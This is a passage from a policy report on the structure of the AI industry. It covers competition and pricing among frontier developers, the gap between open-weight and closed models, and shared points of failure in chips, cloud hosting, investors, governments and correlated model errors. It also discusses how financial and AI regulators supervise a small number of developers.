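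*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly concludes that the industry seems likely to become less competitive over time. Scale and scarce inputs explain why there are five or ten frontier developers instead of a hundred. But for the number to fall to one or two, a developer's lead would have to compound, and the evidence for that was thin when Korinek and Vipra wrote. OpenAI's models, including those sold through Microsoft, accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Less than a year later, sixteen laboratories had passed the original GPT-4 in a ranking based on users' side-by-side comparisons. Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. The leading model would have beaten the fourth-ranked one in only about 58 percent of comparisons.

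### Turnover since 2024

The leading developers have stayed close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 just behind them, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

Newcomers have also arrived, but almost always with rich backers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's investors included Alibaba and Tencent. The latest newcomer is Amazon. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), its Ergo model became the best American open-weight model as soon as the company published the weights on 1 December 2026.

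Some developers have dropped out. The start-up Inflection trained two of the large models on Epoch's 2025 list, but its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in March 2024. As part of the deal, Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra link all three deals to the rising cost of competing. They call the frontier contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", which still seems right, though almost no one can afford those amounts.

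Winning customers from established developers is a separate test for newcomers, and Anthropic's rise is the best-known example. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that 34.4 percent of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic in April 2026, against 32.3 percent for OpenAI. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, which implies it started at about 9 percent. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), a French report on later Ramp data, also puts Anthropic ahead, by 41 percent to 39 percent in May. The exact levels deserve some caution, because the jump from April is too big to treat the two releases as one series.

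This is good evidence that a smaller developer can catch the leader, but weaker evidence that customers leave one developer for another. OpenAI's adoption rose by 0.3 percent over the same year, so Anthropic grew mainly by selling to businesses that were new to AI or added a second supplier. That is easier in a fast-growing market than it will be once most businesses have settled on a supplier. Anthropic was also not a newcomer, since it was five years old and had the backing of Amazon and Google.

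SpaceXAI may be another test of whether newcomers can compete. The share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026, to 6.3 percent. Kharazian expects a three-way race, partly because SpaceXAI has a large supply of computing power. But engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Programmers can compare models on their own code and change tools quickly, so their behaviour may make the rest of the market look more open to newcomers than it is.

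### The price cuts of 2026

Prices are more direct evidence of market power. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the two companies' price changes from June to September. These were the largest cuts to their main token prices, in dollars per million tokens read and written.

| Date | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
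| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |

Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that the two September releases came within hours of each other. Google also launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at half its predecessor's price, according to the Chinese news report *多家美企密集宣布：降价* (凤凰网, 2026).

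Some of the savings don't appear in the main prices. An agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and developers charge less for text that the model has already processed. On 1 September Anthropic kept the main prices of its top public model at $10 for input and $50 for output, but cut the price of rereading from $1 to $0.25. Woolf puts the saving for coding agents at 70 to 75 percent, but it is smaller for agents that write more. If 98 percent of the tokens are reread text and the rest are split evenly between new input and output, the bill falls by 47 percent.

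Falling prices don't prove that a market is competitive, because costs may be falling as well. Anthropic said Opus 5.5's price reflected the model's need for less computing, and even a monopolist would usually pass on part of that saving. OpenAI's price cut for Luna is harder to explain by falling costs. OpenAI took 80 percent off the price of the same model five weeks after announcing it, and the running cost is unlikely to have fallen that much in that time. Either the first price was far above cost or the second was below it. In OpenAI's own comparison, Luna at the old price would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro. So OpenAI may have had some power over the price of cheap models in June, but much less by the end of July.

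Price competition is less visible among the top models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it charged the same $10 and $50 as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1. List prices can't show whether the two companies are competing hard or each sees no reason to undercut the other.

Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited open models and the cheaper releases with helping businesses control their bills. The low prices may not last. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) noted that both companies had to show investors a sustainable business before their planned stock market listings, and a developer can't do that for long by selling at a loss.

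### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models put pressure on prices because any company with suitable chips can sell access to them. A hosting company pays nothing for training, so its fixed cost is small, and under the entry model many such firms can exist. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume on OpenAI's API at the end of March. But hosts can only sell models that someone else has trained, so their effect on prices depends on how good those models are.

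The longest estimate of the gap comes from the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in an evaluation by CAISI (2026) of DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested the model on nine benchmarks, from mathematics to cybersecurity. It then gave each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, chosen to fit the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is

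p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that converts the difference into a probability, one half when ability equals difficulty. On the published scale V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 had about twelve times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent in one mathematics competition, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language. CAISI's estimate is more believable for difficult programming work, because developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen and CAISI chose its tests before it had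 the results.

Other measures mostly give shorter gaps. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

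| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general index | 177 days |

The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because 29 more days had passed. On their release dates, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, with no obvious trend. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider.

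A gap of three to eight months limits how long a leader can charge a premium for any particular ability. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.1. But businesses keep moving to newer models. In October, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in Ramp's data, up slightly from a month earlier. A leader that loses its premium on an older model can earn one again on a newer model, as long as customers pay for the newest abilities.

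The open-weight developers also have to keep paying for training. Meta had income from advertising, and Amazon can earn money by renting out the computers people use to run Ergo. A developer without another source of income may stop publishing its weights when the next model costs ten times as much. Hosting companies, however many there were, would then have no new models to sell.

### What could close the market

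Switching costs are the most obvious protection for an incumbent, but by most accounts they are low. Woolf describes changing models as flipping a setting in a coding tool, and Ramp calls the cost of moving between OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools minimal. Korinek and Vipra worry more about habit, and about flat subscriptions, which discourage people from paying for a second service. Switching is harder for a support chatbot with access to customer records, which needs new tests and security checks before a company can change its model. Customer support grew from 0.8 percent of classified AI spending in June to 13.3 percent in October, but Kharazian expects that work to suit cheaper, faster models, which come from many suppliers.

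The cloud partnerships are harder to judge. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, and its staff reported in January 2025. In a typical deal, the cloud company invests in the developer, which spends much of the money on that company's cloud. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, an opinion piece, draws on the FTC report to argue that such deals tie the most promising developers to the firms they might otherwise displace and put independent laboratories at a disadvantage. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, from an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, adds that cloud companies profit from the demand for computing whichever developer wins.

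The same deals made Anthropic a serious competitor. Without money and chips from Amazon and Google, it could hardly have paid for the models it used to overtake OpenAI among Ramp's business customers. The partnerships made it easier for the developers that the cloud companies picked to compete at the frontier, and probably harder for everyone else. But they also commit Anthropic to buying computing from Google and Amazon, which provides income for two companies that sell competing models.

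AI's contribution to its own development could matter more than any contract. If the best model speeds up research enough, the leader's advantage grows with each generation, and rivals can't catch up however much they spend. Korinek and Vipra add that this happens only if further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. Selling access to the model also weakens the effect, because rivals can use it in their own research. Public results up to December 2026 don't show any one developer pulling away. But a developer could keep its best model private, and outsiders would then learn late that the gap was widening.

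A financial crash could concentrate the industry faster. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the entry model, if annual spending on models fell from $100 billion to $36 billion while training still cost $4 billion, the market would support three firms instead of five. The survivors might not be the firms with the best models, because Google and Meta could fund their AI work from advertising income, while a developer that relies on model sales would still owe its cloud suppliers the agreed sums. Those suppliers would be natural buyers for a developer that could not pay.

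*Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), is also pessimistic about what would follow a crash. It argues that earlier infrastructure booms spread their benefits widely under conditions that are missing in AI. The main exception could be open-weight models, which would keep working after their developers had failed and could give later firms something to build on. They would fall behind, though, if nobody paid to train new ones.

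### What the future structure depends on

The four futures that Gahntz describes combine high or low capital needs with interchangeable or distinct models.

| | Interchangeable models | Distinct models |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capital needs** | Generic AI | Specialized Frontiers |
| **High capital needs** | Brent Crude AI | Big AI |

In Generic AI, training becomes cheap, many companies catch up, and models sell much like medicines after their patents expire. Specialized Frontiers also has many developers, but some keep a lasting advantage in a particular field through private data and close ties to an industry. In Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, models are much the same whoever sells them, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. In Big AI, each generation needs more computing, data and money than the last, customers can't easily substitute one model for another,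 and the largest technology companies dominate.

The number of developers depends mainly on how much capital they need, and their power over customers depends on how interchangeable their models are. Both Brent Crude AI and Big AI would be highly concentrated, but developers could count on high margins only in Big AI. Evidence from 2026 shows that capital needs are high, but it is less clear on whether models are interchangeable. Cheap models have become close to interchangeable, while customers still pay several times as much for the best ones.

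Gahntz argues that only Big AI would justify the valuations of the frontier laboratories. Investors have in effect bet on the future in which developers have the most market power. If competition keeps models interchangeable, customers will pay less, but the developers will be worth less than investors paid and may struggle to raise money for the next training run. Such a disappointment could set off the bust Wheeler describes.

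## Whether the developers are independent of one another

A company that runs its customer service on Claude might keep an OpenAI account as a backup, but the backup is useful only if OpenAI's models keep running when Claude stops. Two developers are independent suppliers only if a single event is unlikely to stop both. By that standard, there are fewer independent suppliers than developers, and the number depends on which event the customer is worried about.

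### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose each of two suppliers is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause that hits both, such as a fault in a data centre they share. Both are then down at once at least 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, which is fifty times as long.

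Let p be the fraction of time that each supplier is down for any reason, and c the fraction of time that a shared cause stops both. If their other failures are independent, then

P(both down) = c + (p − c)²/(1 − c)

The first term covers failures from a shared cause. The second covers cases where the two fail at the same time for separate reasons, and it is usually tiny.

| Share of each supplier's failures with a common cause | Both down | Time per year |
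|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| 5 percent | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| 50 percent | 0.50% | 44 hours |
| All | 1% | 88 hours |

If two suppliers share even 5 percent of their failures, their joint downtime is six times what it would be if they were independent. Adding more suppliers doesn't help much when failures are shared. Three independent suppliers would all be down at once for only half a minute a year, but if they shared half their failures, the figure would still be about 44 hours, because a third supplier reduces only the downtime from independent failures. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. A customer exposed to them gains more from one backup that lacks the shared cause than from several that have it.

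The value of c is hard to estimate for AI developers and varies with the kind of event. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate engineers and software, so a bad update at one is unlikely to stop the other. They are much less independent in chips, data centres, money and law.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Akimitsu found that concentration rises steeply at the steps before the model. These are the scores on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, with the number of equal-sized firms that would produce each score.

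| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three firms with 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm with about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML with 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

A developer that uses three different AI chip designs may still have only one source for some of the steps in making them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which makes them and their customers less dependent on Nvidia. But those chips still need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. They also need advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor into a working chip, and lithography machines, which print the circuits. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed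 for the most advanced chips.

Akimitsu argues that losing supply at these steps is much more dangerous than paying higher prices. When an input becomes more expensive, the product's cost rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium, a metal used in some chips, made up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would make the chip only 0.9 percent more expensive. But without gallium, a factory couldn't make the chip at all. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

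The argument works well for minerals but less well for finished AI chips. One firm supplies about 86 percent of these chips, which account for a large part of a developer's spending, so a dominant supplier can also hurt developers through its prices.

Shocks at these early steps also take a long time to reach customers. If ASML's factory burned down, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Developers would all feel the loss at the same time, over the following years, as they failed to get the new chips they had planned for. The immediate danger is that a second shock could force one developer to stop serving customers, and the others would struggle to find the computing power to take those customers on.

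### Data centres and networks

Hosting failures affect customers within minutes. On 18 November 2025, an oversized configuration file disrupted the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. For several hours, many people could not reach ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic had separate models, staff and owners, but both routed their users' traffic through Cloudflare.

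Such failures are fairly common. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a cloud outage in October 2025 that affected many financial firms. *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy, mentions two more, at Google Cloud in October and Microsoft in November, as signs of how vulnerable European finance is. It also quotes Denis Beau, a deputy governor of the Bank of France, who said that outside suppliers were directly or indirectly involved in 60 percent of the serious incidents reported to French supervisors. Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026) puts the figure for the EU as a whole at about a third. The French figure may be higher because it includes indirect involvement.

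Akimitsu's cloud score of 1,410 probably understates how much AI depends on a few hosts. Leonardo Gambacorta and Vatsala Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, report in *Big techs' AI empire* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly 75 percent of the narrower market for rented computing infrastructure, the part of the cloud business most relevant to AI. Even if the three had equal shares, this market would score at least about 1,800, the American threshold for high concentration.

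A customer can have more developers than hosts, or the reverse. One that buys both Gemini and Claude from Google's cloud has two developers and one host. It could carry on if a government withdrew Claude, but a fault in Google's data centres might stop both models. A customer that buys Claude from both Amazon and Google is protected against a fault at one host, but not against the withdrawal of Claude. The payments company Form3 goes further and runs its own services on several clouds at once, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. Using several clouds costs money. Gambacorta and Shreeti note that the big cloud companies charge customers more for moving data out than the transfer costs the companies, and every additional supplier makes a system harder to manage.

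### Investors in more than one developer

Amazon and Nvidia have each backed both Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has backed Anthropic and Alibaba has backed Moonshot, even though each competes with the company it backed. Gambacorta and Shreeti cite an estimate that large technology companies supplied nearly 67 percent of the capital generative AI firms raised in 2023.

None of this lets Amazon shut down two developers with one decision, and its influence over Anthropic comes more from the computing it sells than from its non-voting shares. Having investors in common mainly exposes the developers to the same financial risk. If AI shares crashed, the same few backers might have to cut their spending on several developers at once. Financial trouble at a developer could also spread to its backers. If Anthropic couldn't pay for the computing it has promised to buy from Amazon and Google, it would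 hurt Amazon, which also backs OpenAI, and Google, which develops Gemini.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In August he warned that investments by AI companies in one another could amplify stress in the markets, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). A funding crisis usually gives customers more warning than an outage, but they may have nowhere safe to go if every alternative developer depends on the same investors.

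### One government over many developers

Five of the ten developers listed at the start of the report are American and four are Chinese, which reduces the number of independent suppliers. Akimitsu's OpenRouter data give an idea of how much. In July 2026, usage was as concentrated as if 8.7 developers had equal shares, but when grouped by country it was as concentrated as if 1.8 countries had equal shares, because Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of usage and American developers for 33 percent.

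The export powers that the US government used against Anthropic in June 2026 apply to the other American developers too. In a dispute with another country, a government could restrict everything its developers supply there, even if it had no objection to any particular model.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a bank can keep running a copy it has already downloaded. But the bank might get no further updates, and its own government could forbid it to use the model.

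### When different models make the same mistakes

The failures discussed so far are interruptions, in which a model stops answering. Several developers' models may also give the same wrong answer while all their services are running normally. The two kinds of dependence are separate, since two models may make the same mistakes or different ones whether or not they share a data centre.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' mistakes are. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Stanford's Helm. Two good models will often agree simply because both are often right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

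On Helm, each question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 percent of the time. On the other leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

More accurate models had more similar errors. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm results implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer on about 74 percent of the questions both got wrong. A shared developer added only about 2 percentage points. Buying from a second developer therefore removes little of the similarity, at least among the strongest models in the study. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87 percent of the questions both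 got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

These numbers may exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree on them more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement on wrong answers, because accurate models give the same correct answer and are marked wrong. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. However, Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

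The study also simulated how shared judgements could affect hiring. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent got none. Part of that gap is reasonable, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere. But a good applicant whom one model misjudges can't count on another employer's model to rate them correctly.

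Changing suppliers doesn't remove a fault that the new supplier shares. If a bank's model misses a certain kind of fraud, a replacement with the same fault will miss it too, and no outage will alert the bank. Comparing the two models' answers exposes an error only when they disagree. Suppose both are wrong in 5 percent of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those. The comparison then misses errors in 3 percent of all cases, and the bank may trust those answers more because the models agreed.

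Many companies use one model to grade another's answers, which can mislead a customer testing a replacement model. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was larger for models from the same company as the grader. A customer can avoid this by checking the replacement's answers against answers that people have verified.

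Shared weaknesses can also interrupt supply. If a government withdraws a model because attackers can get around its safeguards and use it for help, and the same method works on competing models, the government has the same reason to withdraw those too.

### What financial authorities have found

Finance is a useful example of how authorities treat dependence on outside technology, because banks and their supervisors had rules for it before generative AI arrived. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), which draws on responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions, treats a supplier as a danger to the whole system when important services depend on it, many firms use it and they can't easily replace it. Authorities had made some progress in tracking who uses which supplier. But the FSB found little evidence that they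 were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service, which determines how much harm a failure does. It suggested that they collect estimates of how much switching costs and how long it takes.

The best figures came from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. When they asked firms to name their main model suppliers, the top three made up 18 percent of the names in 2022 and 44 percent in 2024. In 2024, firms rated only about 16 percent of their uses of outside AI as highly material to the business. A newer survey by the same authorities found outside AI in 53 percent of high-materiality systems, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The 16 percent is a share of outside AI uses, while the 53 percent is a share of high-materiality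 systems, so the two figures don't show that dependence has tripled. But the newer figure is hard to reconcile with the Financial Stability Board's view in 2025 that firms made limited use of generative AI in critical work, unless most of these systems use older kinds of AI.

The FSB also cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), who found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. Apparently enough investors were already relying on one chatbot for its outages to show up in market data.

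Gambacorta and Shreeti conclude that dependence on a few suppliers creates single points of failure, and that errors, attacks, regulatory changes or geopolitical conflict could disrupt several industries. Bailey warned in his August letter that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, particularly because so many financial firms rely on the same few suppliers (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw in one of those suppliers could reach all of its customers.

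### Critical third parties

The EU and the UK let financial regulators directly supervise some of these suppliers, called critical third parties, whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The EU's powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, and the UK's come from a 2023 law.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | Three European financial authorities | The Treasury |
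| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | 9, in July and November 2026 |
| What overseers can do | Demand information, investigate, inspect, recommend changes, impose penalties in some cases | Demand information, set and enforce rules, require tests, incident reports and expert reviews |
| Dedicated AI developers | None | None |

The European authorities chose the 19 suppliers they designated as critical partly from registers of financial firms' technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026)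 reports that some AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime, though the officials gave no timetable.

In the UK, the Treasury first designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that these companies can now be required to rehearse severe disruptions, assess their own resilience and report incidents in stages to regulators and affected customers. In November the Treasury added Form3, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline and Broadridge.

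Google and Amazon train their own models and are already under both regimes through their cloud businesses, but that doesn't put Gemini or Nova under supervision as such. In the UK, oversight covers only the services on which the financial system depends. It might reach a model that banks use through a cloud company if regulators decided that the service was important enough, but a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't get that protection.

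Designation can make a supplier prepare better for faults and attacks, but it doesn't create a second supplier, and banks remain responsible for managing their dependence on the first. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control European regulators will have over American cloud companies. European inspectors can check whether Google Cloud has working backups, but those backups wouldn't help a bank in Frankfurt if the US government ordered Google to stop serving it.

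## Why few developers may be easier to regulate

Regulatory leverage is a government's ability to change what developers do without unacceptable consequences. It differs from legal authority, which is a power that the law gives to a government. The authority to ban a model, for example, may give a government no leverage if its own hospitals can't do without that model. A government may also have leverage where it has no legal authority, if a developer does what officials ask although no law requires it to.

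### What makes a developer give in

Let C be what it would cost a developer to do as a government asks, L what the developer would lose if the government carried out a threat, and q the probability that the government would do so and that the courts would let it. A developer that cares only about money gives in when

C < q × L

Suppose officials ask a developer for a delay that would cost it $500 million in sales, and hint at a ban that would cost it $6 billion. The developer will agree if it thinks refusing carries more than a one-in-twelve chance of a ban, so the threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful. A state with an unquestioned right to fine the developer $1 million for refusing would have less influence, because the fine is only a five-hundredth of what the delay would cost. Real companies also worry about their reputation and mostly obey the law, so small fines work better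 than this example suggests.

Delay favors the government in a dispute with a developer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers must earn back their costs in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts them. A developer that sues and wins after six months may have missed most of that period. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models using a reading of export law that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. Anthropic still switched the models off the same day.

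The argument that having few developers strengthens this leverage has four premises: the firms are few enough for officials to supervise each one; officials can identify them; their people, money and data centres are within the government's reach; and when a regulated developer stops doing something, others don't do it instead.

### Supervising each developer

If a thorough yearly review of one developer costs $5 million, reviewing five costs $25 million and reviewing 200 costs $1 billion. Staff would be an even tighter limit. With a team of 15 specialists for each developer, a regulator would need 75 people to review five developers and 3,000 to review 200, and there may not be that many qualified people who would work for a regulator.

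Some kinds of regulation are practical only when there are few developers. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a claim, for instance that releasing a model won't noticeably help criminals break into computers. It then splits the claim into parts: the model fails at the hardest steps of an attack, its safeguards block most requests for help with the other steps, and staff would soon spot an account that got through. It supports each part with evidence, such as test results or records of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and the regulator looks for the weakest part. Reviewers have to understand each company's model and safeguards, and much of that work doesn't carry over to the next company.

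Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that operators of nuclear power plants already have to make such cases. Belfield would first require developers to notify the government before large training runs, then to submit a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps to wait for approval.

Rules can also apply to the developer as a whole. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law might apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials could then examine how the company protects its weights, how it treats employees who report problems, and which models it uses only internally. A law that applies only once a model is released could miss all of these.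 According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

Regular inspection is another option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can notice when daily practice departs from the paperwork. Belfield proposes something similar for large data centres: operators would report how they use their chips, auditors would check the reports, and inspectors might eventually visit to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

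Current laws require less than this, but they treat developers individually. Each large developer writes its own safety framework, a document setting out how it will test for and respond to severe risks. The EU's version is a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
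|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer sends it to the Commission's AI Office |
| New model | Public report on the model and its risks | Public report on the model and its risks | Detailed risk report to the AI Office |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
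| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $65 billion in annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's level in 2026, takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, while 3 percent of its annual revenue is nearly $2 billion. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protects employees who report dangers. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a third-party audit, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026).

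Companies that write their own frameworks may set standards that are too low. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. This objection is stronger against the American state laws than against the EU's, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. But even in Europe, officials need enough expertise to tell a good framework from a poor one.

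That expertise is the main problem for the first premise, because the regulator's workload depends on the number of models released as well as the number of firms. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, question whether CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, has the staff to review every important model for 90 days. They cite a recent three-month period with six releases. At that rate, an average of six models would be under review at any time. A 30-day limit would reduce the average to two, but leave less time to find problems.

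Saif Khan, an adviser in the Biden administration, said that the Trump administration had not hired the experts it needed for such decisions, according to PYMNTS. Bommasani and colleagues recommend outside auditors and protections for whistleblowers, which can make up for some of the shortage. Having few developers makes close supervision affordable, but a government still has to pay for it and find experts to do it.

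### Finding the developers

A government can't supervise a developer it doesn't know about. Until recently this was a minor problem, because training a frontier model took a great many chips in large, power-hungry buildings. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could see which companies were gathering those resources and roughly predict a model's capability from the scale of its training run. Belfield expected this to leave regulators with five to ten of the world's largest companies to supervise, and compared the AI chip supply chain favourably with that for nuclear material. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

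Caputo doubts that this will last. If developers get more of their progress from methods other than ever larger pretraining runs, regulators will be able to infer less about what a model can do from its training compute. Pretraining has continued to matter since Caputo wrote, but the objection doesn't depend on that changing, because DeepSeek already comes close to the frontier with less compute than the leaders.

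Officials can update the tests they use to identify developers. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without new legislation, whereas California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. A rule based on research spending would also cover a company that trains efficiently but employs hundreds of researchers. Finding out about new models is harder than identifying the firms that build them. OpenAI is well known, but it can finish a powerful model months before outsiders hear of it, which is a good reason to require reports on internal use.

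### What each government can reach

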